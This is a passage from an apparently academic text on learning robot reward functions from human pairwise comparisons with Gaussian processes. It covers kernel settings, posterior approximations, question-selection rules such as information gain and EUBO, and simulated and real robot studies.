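The example assumed a lengthscale of ℓ = 10 km/h. With a lengthscale of 1 km/h, the fitted rewards of A and B would be 0.38 and −0.38, but the prediction at 45 km/h would be zero, so the person would have to answer questions about nearly every speed. With a lengthscale of 100 km/h, the prior would make the rewards at 50 and 60 km/h almost equal. The fitted difference would be 0.008 and the predicted chance of getting the same answer again would be 50.3%, so the model would treat the answer as noise.

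Nobody observes rewards, so the algorithm has to set the lengthscale from the answers. Chu and Ghahramani choose the settings that maximise the evidence, the probability of all the answers averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation gives a formula for it:

evidence ≈ exp(−S(f̂)) × |I + KW|^(−1/2)

The first factor rewards a good fit, and the determinant penalises settings so flexible that they could have fitted almost any answers.

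Choosing a lengthscale takes at least two answers, because by symmetry the evidence for a single answer is ½ whatever ℓ is. Suppose the person prefers 50 to 60 km/h and then 60 to 70. The exact evidence is 27% with a lengthscale of 20 km/h and 20% with a lengthscale of 1 km/h. The long lengthscale does better because it makes a steady trend likely. With the short one, the first answer suggests only that 60 is a poor speed, so the person would probably prefer 70 to it as well. If the person does prefer 70 to 60, the short lengthscale does better, with evidence of 30% against 23%.

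Two answers change the odds between a lengthscale of 1 km/h and one of 20 km/h by a factor of only about 1.4, so a few comparisons leave a wide range of settings plausible. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that samples rewards and settings together by a random walk, rather than picking one setting. Averaging predictions over the samples takes more computation, but the uncertainty in the predicted reward then includes uncertainty about the lengthscale. Some methods choose their settings using information that a robot learning from people wouldn't have. Menn and colleagues point out that POP-BO, a search method with a theoretical guarantee, needs direct measurements of the reward to do this.

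Features can also have separate lengthscales. A person may care about a 1-metre difference in distance to another car but not about a 1-degree difference in heading. With a long lengthscale for heading, answers about trajectories with one heading help predict the reward of trajectories with another, and a very long lengthscale removes heading from the model. Researchers call this automatic relevance determination. The drawback is having to estimate d lengthscales from the answers instead of one.

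Chu and Ghahramani tested whether this is worthwhile on five data sets. They used measured quantities, such as house prices, to decide which item in each pair should win. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions on 20,000 new pairs, averaged over 20 random selections of training pairs.

| Data set | Training comparisons | Features | One shared lengthscale | One lengthscale per feature |
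|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 14.43 | 16.56 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 17.78 | 18.26 |
| Machine CPU | 500 | 6 | 12.12 | 12.86 |
| Boston Housing | 700 | 13 | 12.85 | 10.44 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 17.29 | 17.35 |

Separate lengthscales clearly helped only for house prices, where there were 700 comparisons for 13 features. They did worst with 100 comparisons for 27 features. Unlike these training pairs, human answers contain mistakes, so a robot would probably need more answers per feature before separate lengthscales helped.

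Unlike S, the evidence can have several peaks, so Chu and Ghahramani advise starting the search for the best settings from several points and keeping the result with the highest evidence. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learned from demonstrations by maximising over the rewards and the kernel settings at once. They found that their objective could grow without limit as the kernel's scale or its feature weights shrank to zero, so they added a prior that penalises such settings. Maximising the evidence avoids this problem because the evidence is the probability of a finite set of answers and can't exceed 1.

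Even with well-chosen lengthscales, a Gaussian process models the reward as equally smooth everywhere. A driver may not care whether the next car is 40 or 60 metres away but care a great deal whether it is 1 or 3. With a lengthscale short enough for close distances, the model needs more comparisons than necessary at large ones. Levine and colleagues deal with this by passing each feature through an S-shaped curve, which stretches one part of its range and compresses the rest. The curve's position and steepness must then be learned too.

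The noise level σ determines how strongly each answer affects the fitted reward. If σ is too large, the reward stays flat even when the answers are consistent, and if it is too small, the reward fits even the mistaken answers. Chu and Ghahramani fix the kernel's scale at 1 and learn σ, instead of fixing σ and learning the scale of the rewards.

The probit formula also assumes that the noise in each answer is independent. This assumption can fail if a robot replays the same recording in several comparisons and an irrelevant detail, such as a shaky camera, makes it look bad each time. Benavoli simulated this kind of error with 80 comparisons between 16 temperatures, where each temperature had one fixed disturbance. The usual model fitted the disturbances as if they were preferences and understated its uncertainty. A model with one shared noise term per temperature recovered the reward much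 better. If each recording appears in only one comparison, the two models are equivalent.

### The error in the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation centres its normal distribution on the most probable rewards, which can differ from the mean rewards. An answer of "A is better" makes negative values of f(A) − f(B) unlikely, but does little to limit how large a positive difference might be. The exact posterior for this difference therefore has a longer tail on the positive side, and its mean lies above its peak.

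In the speed example, the exact mean of the difference is 0.470, and the Laplace approximation gives 0.430. The exact predicted probability of a repeated answer is 64.5%, compared with 63.5% under Laplace, which is close enough for most purposes. If the person is ten times as reliable, with √2 σ = 0.1, the exact mean rises to 0.70, but the Laplace value falls to 0.23 because a small gap is now enough to explain the answer. The exact probability of a repeat is then 95%, compared with 73% under Laplace. The error therefore grows as people become more consistent. Both versions still rank A above B, but the error mostly affects the uncertainty, which is used to choose the next question.

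Expectation propagation is more accurate than the Laplace approximation. It replaces each answer's Φ term with a normal curve and adjusts these curves one at a time until together they match the posterior as well as possible. With a single answer, its mean and variance for the difference are exact, and in the low-noise example it predicts a repeat with probability 90%. Bıyık and colleagues chose Laplace because it is faster and a person is waiting for the next question.

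A GP can also be fitted without approximating the posterior's shape. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that a GP prior combined with probit answers gives a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the GP whose distributions can lean to one side. To draw a reward from it, the algorithm adds two random quantities, one from an ordinary normal distribution and one from a normal distribution cut off so that its values fit the answers. The second is harder to sample, but a recent method does so without discarding any draws, and the algorithm can reuse the same draws for every new behaviour it evaluates.

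Benavoli and colleagues say the Laplace approximation is usually very poor. In their tests, searches with the exact posterior found good options in fewer comparisons and with less computing time. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) compares Laplace, expectation propagation and the exact posterior on one set of comparisons with identical kernel settings. The exact posterior was skewed, and neither approximation matched it. That example used a kernel variance of 50, which makes large reward differences likely and so favours a skewed posterior. Maximising the evidence is still approximate, because it requires a high-dimensional normal probability, which Benavoli and colleagues bound by splitting the data into random groups of 30 answers.

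### Other models built on kernels

Some methods keep the kernel but don't compute the posterior. Kernel logistic regression replaces the probit model with Bradley-Terry and computes only the most probable rewards. The result is again a sum of bumps around the compared behaviours, and standard logistic regression software can fit it. It doesn't show where the reward is uncertain, but a designer can add a Laplace step to estimate this. The skew GP can't be used here because, as Benavoli notes, a logistic model of the answers gives no exact formula for the posterior.

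GLISp, another search method, also describes the reward as a weighted sum of bumps (radial basis functions). It chooses the weights by optimisation so that preferred options score higher than rejected ones. This is simple and quick, but without a posterior the method needs a separate rule to steer it toward untried options, such as one based on their distance from those already tried. GLISp places a bump on every option it has tried, so the number of weights grows with the data. This makes it non-parametric under the definition used here, though Menn and colleagues class it as parametric.

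A different approach is to model the answers directly, with a function g(x, y) that is positive when the person prefers x to y. Bıyık and colleagues object that such a model takes 2d inputs instead of d, which adds computation, and predicts the outcome of a comparison without giving a reward. The force of this objection depends on the kernel. If g(x, y) is the difference f(x) − f(y) and f has a GP prior with kernel k, then g is also a GP, with kernel

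k_pref = k(x, x') + k(y, y') − k(x, y') − k(y, x')

Benavoli shows that fitting g with this kernel is equivalent to fitting f in the usual way. For any fixed behaviour a, g(x, a) still gives the reward up to the usual constant. The practical advantage of fitting g is that the problem becomes ordinary yes-or-no classification, for which GP software already exists.

Other kernels for pairs do not assume a reward function. For example, k(x, x')k(y, y') − k(x, y')k(y, x') guarantees only that preferring x to y means not preferring y to x. It allows cycles, such as preferring a fast route to a smooth one, the smooth one to a scenic one, and the scenic one to the fast one. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* uses a GP over pairs to capture such preferences, which no single reward function can represent. Benavoli argues that apparent cycles usually have a cause, such as noise,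 near-ties or conflicting goals, and that modelling the cause is more accurate than assuming that the person is irrational. Cycles are also a problem for a robot's planner, because there is no best behaviour to look for when every option loses to another one.

### From single steps to whole trajectories

So far x has described a whole trajectory, but a GP can also score single steps, as most neural rewards do. Let r be a GP over the features of a single step, with kernel k, and let the reward of a trajectory be the sum R(ξ) = Σ_t r(x_t). Sums of jointly normal variables are themselves jointly normal, so R is also a GP. Its kernel adds up the covariances between every step of one trajectory and every step of the other:

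Cov(R(ξ), R(ξ')) = Σ_t Σ_t' k(x_t, x'_t')

With this kernel, the algorithm can use the same fitting procedure to learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. To predict the reward r(x) of a single step x, it uses the covariance between r(x) and each trajectory's total reward. This covariance is Σ_t k(x, x_t).

Suppose one two-step trajectory drives at 50 km/h throughout and another drives at 50 and then 60. The shared step cancels out of the difference in total reward, so the prior variance of that difference is 0.787, the same as when the person compared the two speeds directly. When longer trajectories differ at many steps, the person's answer changes the estimated rewards of all those steps, and it takes further comparisons to identify which step mattered. Computing the kernel also takes many evaluations of k, 40,000 for two trajectories of 200 steps.

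Levine and colleagues provide evidence that per-step GP rewards transfer to new settings, although their method learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons. In a 32 × 32 grid world, the reward depended on the distances to objects of two colours, and no weighted sum of the features could express it. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the GP's rewards produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, and they also worked when the researchers moved the objects. A linear method did worse, even with 128 demonstrations. A comparison carries less information than an eight-step demonstration, so the same result would take more than 16 comparisons.

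The GP's return to zero matters more when rewards are summed over steps. The GP predicts a reward of zero for each unfamiliar step, so the robot may linger in unfamiliar states if familiar ones have negative rewards and the task's length isn't fixed. Comparisons of equally long clips can't correct this, because adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the difference between the clips' totals.

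### The cost of more comparisons

If every question shows two new trajectories, the matrix K has 2N rows and 4N² entries after N comparisons, and inverting it takes work proportional to N³. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore multiplies the work by eight. With 100 comparisons, K has 200 rows and an ordinary computer inverts it in milliseconds. With 10,000 comparisons, the number used to learn some neural rewards for robot arms, K has 20,000 rows, takes up 3.2 gigabytes and needs a million times as much work to invert. The algorithm also repeats this kind of calculation many times while it searches for f̂ and the best kernel settings.

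Reusing trajectories keeps the matrix smaller, because its size depends on the number of distinct trajectories. In Chu and Ghahramani's test with 201 documents, the GP's computing time barely changed as the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 1,000, while a competing method's time grew roughly as that number to the power of 2.2. A robot that draws its questions from a fixed pool of trajectories also benefits. If every trajectory is new, the algorithm can use k_pref to work with reward differences instead. The matrix then has one row per comparison instead of two, which cuts the work of inverting it by a factor of eight.

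For larger data sets, the usual approach is to use inducing points, a small number of representative behaviours whose rewards are used to approximate all the others. With a fixed number of them, computation grows only in proportion to N, as Benavoli notes. The number of points needed depends on the reward. Levine and colleagues remark that two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two flat regions, but since the reward isn't known in advance, the points have to cover the whole range of features that the robot might encounter.

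## Choosing which comparison to ask next

An answer carries at most one bit of information, and much less if the algorithm could already predict it or the person had to guess. Random questions often waste the person's time for one of these reasons. An algorithm with a posterior over rewards can avoid both problems, because it can compute the probability of each answer and how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the reward rather than from the person guessing. It scores many possible pairs with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful each comparison would be, and asks about the pair with the highest score.

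### Expected information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the probability of an answer of "A" is p, the entropy of the answer is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero when the answer is certain. The unknown reward function f also has an entropy, H(f), and a useful answer reduces it. Since the algorithm doesn't know the answer q in advance, it averages over the possible answers:

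information gain = H(f) − E_q[ H(f | q) ]

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out two problems with using this formula directly. A GP assigns a reward to infinitely many behaviours, so its entropy is poorly defined. The algorithm would also have to compute a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question.

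Bayes' rule offers a way around both. It implies that p(f | q)/p(f) = p(q | f)/p(q), so

information gain = E[ log₂ p(f | q)/p(f) ] = E[ log₂ p(q | f)/p(q) ] = H(q) − E_f[ H(q | f) ]

The last form contains only entropies of the answer, which has two possible values. H(q) is the uncertainty about what the person will say, given everything the algorithm has learned so far. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the algorithm knew the reward function exactly, because the person is inconsistent. The difference is the uncertainty that an answer can remove. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer, but the algorithm can't predict what the answer will be.

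The earlier example with three possible drivers shows that the two forms agree. The drivers care about speed, distance or both, and they choose B with probability 12%, 88% and 50% respectively. Each driver is equally likely, so the overall probability of B is 50% and H(q) is 1 bit. The drivers' own entropies are 0.53, 0.53 and 1 bit, which average 0.69, so the information gain is 0.31 bits. The other form gives the same gain, since the entropy over the drivers falls from 1.58 bits to 1.27.

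### The formula for a Gaussian process

With a linear reward, an algorithm can draw a thousand weight vectors from the posterior and reuse them to score every question. A GP has no such list of weights, and drawing rewards for every candidate trajectory is slow. Houlsby and colleagues derived an approximate formula instead. Let m and v be the posterior mean and variance of f(x_1) − f(x_2), in units where √2 σ = 1. Then

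information gain ≈ h( Φ( m/√(v + 1) ) ) − (C/√(v + C²)) exp( −m² / (2(v + C²)) )

with C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04. The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer. For the second, the exact entropy of a person's answer when the reward difference is z is h(Φ(z)). This is almost the same shape as the bell curve exp(−z²/(π ln 2)), whose average over a normal distribution has a simple formula. Houlsby and colleagues report that this replacement adds an error of at most 0.27%.

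For other noise levels, one can divide m by √2 σ and v by 2σ² before using the formula. Bıyık and colleagues give a version that includes σ, but its second term uses a noise variance of σ², while their response model implies 2σ².

If both options are the same behaviour, m and v are zero. The first term is then h(½) = 1 and the second is C/C = 1, so the information gain is zero, which is the lowest possible value.

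The table applies the formula to the earlier speed example, in which the person has said only that 50 km/h is better than 60.

| Next question | Uncertainty about the answer | Person's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 50 km/h | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 49 or 50 km/h | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 or 60 km/h again | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 50 or 100 km/h | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
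| 60 or 100 km/h | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 20 or 100 km/h | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The answer is hard to predict in every row, so the first column alone would be a poor guide to which question to ask. The second column distinguishes the rows, because 49 and 50 km/h almost certainly have similar rewards and the person would be guessing between them. Noise in the person's answers also limits how much we can learn from any question. The best question here yields 0.41 bits, but comparing 20 with 100 km/h would yield 0.93 bits if the person were ten times as reliable.

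The same approach can account for uncertainty about the kernel's settings, such as its lengthscale. If the algorithm has a posterior over lengthscales, it can average over them and choose questions only to learn about the reward, or it can choose questions that also help determine the lengthscale.

### Volume removal and questions that are too hard

Volume removal is an older rule that amounts to using only the uncertainty about the answer. The volume removed is the total probability that the candidate rewards lose in a Bayesian update before the algorithm rescales them. An answer of "A" removes 1 − p and an answer of "B" removes p, so the expected volume removed is

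p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 50%. Bıyık and Sadigh instead maximise the smaller of the two volumes, which peaks at the same point.

When a question compares a trajectory with itself, either answer has a 50% chance under every candidate reward. The answer therefore halves every candidate's probability, and rescaling restores the original distribution. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that this useless question still achieves the highest possible score under volume removal. The paper also gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Splitting the range in half leads to asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 m/s is better, and nobody could tell those speeds apart.

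Volume removal still worked well in earlier experiments. According to *Asking Easy Questions*, this is because the search for the highest-scoring question tends to stop at a local maximum, and the questions found there can be more informative than the highest-scoring one. Letting people answer "about equal" also helps, because identical trajectories then no longer get the top score.

Information gain did better with or without that option. In four simulated tasks with linear rewards, it learned the weights faster and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers. The researchers then tested both rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 using a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks,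 they also preferred the trajectories that the robot learned from those questions.

Both rules look only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. With information gain, an algorithm that chooses from a finite set of questions needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best sequence to collect 90% as much information.

Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a penalty in bits, for instance for the time it takes to answer, and the algorithm stops when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that this is optimal if the aim is to maximise total information minus total penalties, because earlier answers can only reduce the information expected from later questions. A question that isn't worth asking now therefore won't be worth asking later.

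### Searching only for the best behaviour

In the speed example, comparing 60 with 100 km/h is as informative as comparing 50 with 100, even though 60 has already lost to 50. Asking about 60 makes sense for reward learning, but for reward optimisation it uses a question on a speed that is unlikely to be the best.

One remedy would be to maximise information about which trajectory is best instead of information about f. Bıyık and colleagues rejected this as too slow because, for each trajectory that might be best, the algorithm would have to draw many reward functions and discard those with a different maximum.

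Instead, they fix one option to the trajectory with the highest predicted reward and choose the other by information gain. In the example, the GP predicts the highest reward at about 45 km/h, and comparing that speed with 100 km/h yields 0.39 bits. This is only slightly less than the 0.41 bits available without the restriction, and the answer bears directly on whether to replace 45 km/h as the predicted best speed.

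Thompson sampling is simpler, and it is very fast because it never has to score pairs. It draws one complete reward function from the posterior, finds the trajectory that maximises it, and compares that trajectory with the winner of the previous comparison. The chance that a trajectory becomes the challenger is therefore about equal to its posterior probability of being the best. Trajectories with uncertain rewards are sometimes chosen because some draws give them high rewards, while clearly poor ones rarely are.

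### Expected utility and the knowledge gradient

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, start from the decision that the algorithm has to make at the end. If it had to recommend one option now, it should pick the one with the highest expected reward. A question is valuable if its answer is likely to lead to a better recommendation. The knowledge gradient measures this value:

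KG(x_1, x_2) = E_q[ max_x E[f(x) | q] ] − max_x E[f(x)]

To compute it, the algorithm has to find the best recommendation after each possible answer, for every pair it considers. Lin and colleagues replace this with a much simpler score, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

EUBO(x_1, x_2) = E[ max( f(x_1), f(x_2) ) ] = μ_1 Φ(m/s) + μ_2 Φ(−m/s) + s φ(m/s)

Here μ_1 and μ_2 are the predicted rewards, m is their difference and s is the standard deviation of f(x_1) − f(x_2). The score is higher when either option has a high predicted reward and when the difference between their rewards is more uncertain.

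If people never make mistakes, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest knowledge gradient. After any question, the algorithm recommends one option if the answer is "A" and another if it is "B". Asking the person to compare those two options and recommending the winner would be at least as good on average, and the expected reward from doing so is their EUBO. So no question can lead to a higher expected reward than asking about the pair with the highest EUBO.

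In the speed example, EUBO is 0.67 for comparing 50 with 100 km/h and 0.46 for comparing 60 with 100 km/h, although both comparisons have the same information gain. Replacing 50 km/h with the favourite, 45 km/h, raises EUBO to 0.71.

With noisy answers, EUBO is only an approximation, because the person may pick the worse option. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for Bradley-Terry answers, the expected reward after asking the EUBO question is at most 0.28/β below the best achievable with error-free answers. This loss is small for a consistent person (large β), but the bound is too loose to be informative for a very inconsistent one.

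Astudillo and colleagues also explain why expected improvement, a popular rule for searches with measured scores, can fail with comparisons. The rule favours options that might beat the best one found so far, so it tends not to show that best option again. This is reasonable when each test gives a score, because measuring the same option twice adds little information. With comparisons, however, the main way to judge a new option is to show it next to a good one. In their tests with up to 150 questions, expected improvement performed about as well as EUBO early on but then tended to stall. EUBO outperformed all the other methods on all but one problem.

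An exact formula for the knowledge gradient arrived only recently. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, use the fact that an answer of "x_1 is better" under the probit model is equivalent to learning that f(x_1) − f(x_2) + ε is positive, where ε is normal noise. This gives the updated mean reward of any option x exactly:

E[ f(x) | x_1 preferred ] = μ(x) + (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) · Cov[ f(x), f(x_1) − f(x_2) ] / √(v + 1), with τ = m/√(v + 1)

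An option's predicted reward rises if it resembles the winner more than the loser. For the first answer in the speed example, the formula gives a mean difference of 0.470 between 50 and 60 km/h, which matches the exact value from the previous section. This update is exact, but the GP that supplies μ and v is an approximation if it was fitted to earlier answers.

The computation searches for four options at once, the two to show and the best one to recommend after each possible answer. Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient on six mathematical functions with 2 to 7 inputs, averaging over 20 runs. When simulated people made mistakes on 10% of comparisons among the best 1% of options, it beat random choice, expected improvement and EUBO on five of the six functions. It remained competitive at a 30% error rate.

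EUBO did slightly better in a separate error-free test, ending 0.0182 below the best possible value, compared with 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. EUBO placed both options close to the estimated peak, while the knowledge gradient placed them on either side of it. Close pairs are risky with a real person, who may not see the difference, but not when answers contain no errors. The knowledge gradient's calculations included noise that the test didn't have, which made its choices too cautious. The knowledge gradient's advantage therefore depends on a reasonable estimate of the noise.

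### The rules on simulated robots

Bıyık and colleagues compared four ways of choosing questions for reward optimisation on three simulated robots. Driver is the four-feature driving simulation described earlier. Tosser hits a falling capsule toward baskets and has two features, the capsule's maximum horizontal range and its number of flips. Swimmer has three links and ten features, its states and actions averaged over time. For each robot, they ran 50 simulations with up to 200 comparisons and measured regret, the reward lost by choosing the trajectory the model ranks highest.

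| Robot | Lowest regret early | Lowest regret late |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | One option fixed to the current best | Full information gain |
| Tosser | All about equal except random | All about equal except random |
| Swimmer | One option fixed to the current best | One option fixed to the current best |

Choosing questions at random did significantly worse than the other methods. Fixing one option worked best at first because it didn't use questions to rank poor trajectories. On Driver, full information gain eventually overtook it. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that fixing one option sometimes leaves too little exploration of a region that looks poor but contains the best trajectory. The same reversal might happen on Swimmer after more than 200 comparisons, but longer runs required too much computation to test this.

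Thompson sampling started competitively on Swimmer but ended with higher regret than the rule with one option fixed. On Driver, it ended behind both information-gain rules. Bıyık and colleagues suggest this may be because, as Thompson sampling finds good trajectories, it tends to compare two that are nearly equal, which makes the answers noisy. They didn't test this directly.

The computing times differ far more than the regrets. The table shows the average time in seconds to choose one question from a pool of 1,000 trajectories.

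| Rule | Driver | Tosser | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information gain | 83.4 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| One option fixed | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Random | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00006 |

Full information gain is slow because it scores every pair of trajectories, and 1,000 trajectories form 499,500 pairs. Fixing one option leaves only 999. Over 200 comparisons, the person would wait a total of more than four and a half hours with the full rule and 24 seconds with one option fixed. The full rule's small late advantage on Driver hardly justifies that wait. A designer who needs the full rule for reward learning could score a random sample of the pairs instead, at the risk of missing the best one.

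Fixing one option works poorly for reward learning. In all three tasks, this method and Thompson sampling predicted answers to new comparisons badly because they had asked mainly about good trajectories. Choosing questions by full information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random in these tasks, but this result depends on the test set. In most trajectories made from random actions, little happens; a car may barely move, for example. Random questions can look as good or better when the test consists mostly of such trajectories, so the researchers selected test trajectories with varied features.

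The optimisation experiment also favours GPs because the researchers drew the true rewards from the GP's own prior, which made the model's assumptions correct. A real person's reward may not fit the kernel so well, and the GP's uncertainty would then be a less reliable guide to the next question. The comparison didn't include EUBO or the knowledge gradient, so the results of those two methods on mathematical functions have yet to be confirmed on these robots.

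### Other models with a usable posterior

None of these rules requires a GP in principle. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives the same expression for information gain for any model with a probability distribution over its parameters. Astudillo and colleagues define EUBO for general priors and use a GP only in their experiments. *Asking Easy Questions* showed that a linear reward with a sampled posterior can also be used to choose comparisons actively.

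Active querying is harder when the reward is a neural network. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the network's many parameters make active querying impractical or cancel its benefit. The mixed results with ensembles of three networks support this, but they may reflect a crude estimate of uncertainty more than a limit of neural networks. Some methods use a Kalman filter to maintain a posterior for a neural reward, with the aim of making active querying practical.

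A GP combines a flexible reward with a posterior that lets the algorithm score a question using a short formula. The flexibility matters because a posterior describes uncertainty only among the rewards that the model can represent. After the first answer in the speed example, comparing 20 with 100 km/h has an expected information gain of 0.71 bits under the linear reward from the previous section, against 0.41 bits under the GP. The question scores very well under the linear model because extreme speeds reveal the slope most clearly. But if the person likes 50 km/h and dislikes both extremes, the answer reveals little about what they want. The algorithm may keep choosing extremes, and its posterior may narrow around a slope that doesn't describe the person's preferences. Random questions would sometimes compare 50 with 20 and 50 with 100, and a designer could see from those answers that no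 straight line fits them.

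## Gaussian-process and linear rewards compared on robots

Bıyık and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of GP and linear rewards. Their 2020 study tested both on two simulated robots, Driver and Tosser, and then on a real robot with ten people. Their 2023 extension added a third simulated robot, Swimmer.

### Three simulated robots

For each run, the researchers simulated a person by drawing a random reward function, either linear or quadratic in the features, with coefficients from a standard normal distribution. The simulated person answered according to the probit formula. For each model, the researchers selected up to 200 questions by information gain, using the same set of trajectories for both. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

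They then tested how well each model predicted the person's error-free answers about new trajectories. To get a varied test set, they used Poisson disk sampling, which rejects any trajectory whose features are too close to those of one already accepted. They measured accuracy and average log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

| Robot | Features | True reward linear | True reward quadratic |
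|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | Linear model learns faster, GP catches up | GP better |
| Tosser | 2 | Linear model learns faster, GP catches up | GP better |
| Swimmer | 10 | Linear model better, GP still improving after 200 answers | GP better |

With a quadratic true reward, the linear model's results varied widely between runs, because some quadratics are nearly straight over the feature's range and others curve strongly. Suppose a feature x is spread evenly from −1 to 1. If the true reward is 3x + 0.1x², a linear model ranks almost every pair correctly. If it is −x², the reward peaks at x = 0 and a linear model does no better than guessing. With this much variation, five runs are too few to estimate the GP's average advantage precisely.

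The quadratic tests also left out an obvious parametric baseline, a linear reward with squares and products added as features. It would have had the same form as the true reward, with 5 weights for Tosser, 14 for Driver and 65 for Swimmer, and 200 comparisons should be plenty to learn 5 or 14 weights. The GP's advantage in these tests is that it doesn't need those features to be added.

When the true reward was linear, the GP eventually matched the linear model on Driver and Tosser, but on Swimmer it was still behind after 200 answers. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this gap to the number of features, which is plausible given the kernel. If two trajectories differ by half a lengthscale in every feature, the correlation between their rewards is 0.78 with two features, 0.61 with four and 0.29 with ten, so each answer gives less information about other trajectories as the number of features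 grows. But Swimmer also uses averaged states and actions instead of the designed features used for the other two robots, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features.

The researchers suggest combining the two models by tracking the probability that the true reward is linear and choosing questions accordingly. A simpler option would be to add the linear kernel to the squared-exponential one. The GP would then learn a linear trend plus a correction, and could rely on the trend when there are too few answers to determine the correction.

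The simulated people were also unusually easy to learn from, because their errors followed the formula that the GP assumes and their preferences never changed. Real people get tired, press the wrong key and change their minds, which could affect a flexible model differently from a rigid one.

### Mini-golf with a real robot

In the test with people, a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm, hit a golf ball toward eight targets. Bıyık and colleagues recruited ten people aged 19 to 28. Each person first gave every target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot had no access to the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features of the reward.

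Each person then answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order. A GP chose 15 by information gain, a linear model chose another 15 the same way, and 15 were random questions for training a second GP. The remaining five were also random and served as a test. Afterwards, the robot played the best shot according to each of the three learned rewards, and the person rated each shot from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good) without knowing which reward had produced it. The table gives the average ratings with their standard errors.

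| Model and questions | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| GP, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| GP, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The GP with chosen questions did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. But the accuracy result is based on only 50 answers, five from each of ten people. The GP predicted 37 of them correctly and each alternative predicted 31. The ratings are stronger evidence because the differences are larger and because people rated the shot itself, which is what they want from the robot.

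The GP predicted answers better than the linear model when the questions were well chosen, but not when they were random. Even with random questions, its best shots received higher ratings, perhaps because the rating depends only on where the reward peaks.

### What a fairer linear model might have done

A linear reward in speed and angle couldn't have solved this task for most people, however many questions they answered. It can represent only a preference for harder or softer shots and for shots further to the left or right, so its best shot is always near a corner of the robot's range of speeds and angles, never at a target in the middle. The linear model occasionally received a high rating when the person's favourite target was near an edge.

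Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward could work with other features, such as the ball's distance to each target. With d_i as the distance from where the ball lands to target i, the reward would be

R = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_8 d_8

A large negative weight on one distance creates a peak at that target. For any eight scores, there are weights that reproduce them exactly at the eight targets, because the matrix of distances between distinct points is always invertible. The reward could still be wrong between the targets.

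Fifteen comparisons can't always determine the full ranking of eight targets, even if every answer is correct, because 15 answers distinguish at most 32,768 possibilities and there are 40,320 possible rankings. But seven comparisons would be enough to find the favourite, as in a knockout tournament, if the robot simply aimed at each target and the person always answered correctly. With 15 comparisons, a linear reward with distance features might therefore have earned ratings close to the GP's, or higher.

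Such a comparison would favour the linear model in another way, because someone would have to tell the robot where the targets are, whereas the GP's reward was learned from the person's answers alone. A linear baseline without that information could use speed, angle, their squares and their product, with five weights. It could put a single peak anywhere in the range, which might be enough for a good shot, but it couldn't represent eight separate targets.

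The study included neither baseline. The gap between 6.9 and 3.4 therefore shows how much a GP can help when the available features suit a linear reward badly, but not whether a designer who can measure the distances should use one.

### Handing over a bottle

Several groups have used GP rewards to adjust a robot's settings to a person. The inputs to the GP are usually the settings, such as step length, instead of features measured from a trajectory. A GP suits this problem because there are few settings and the best value is often somewhere in the middle of the range.

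Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, taught a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand to pass a water bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. They tuned seven parameters. Two set the distances at which the robot starts and stops tracking the person's hand by camera, four set how stiffly the arm resists being pushed, and one sets how the fingers open as the person takes the weight. The Gaussian process took the speed of the person's hand as an eighth input, so it could learn a different handover for a runner.

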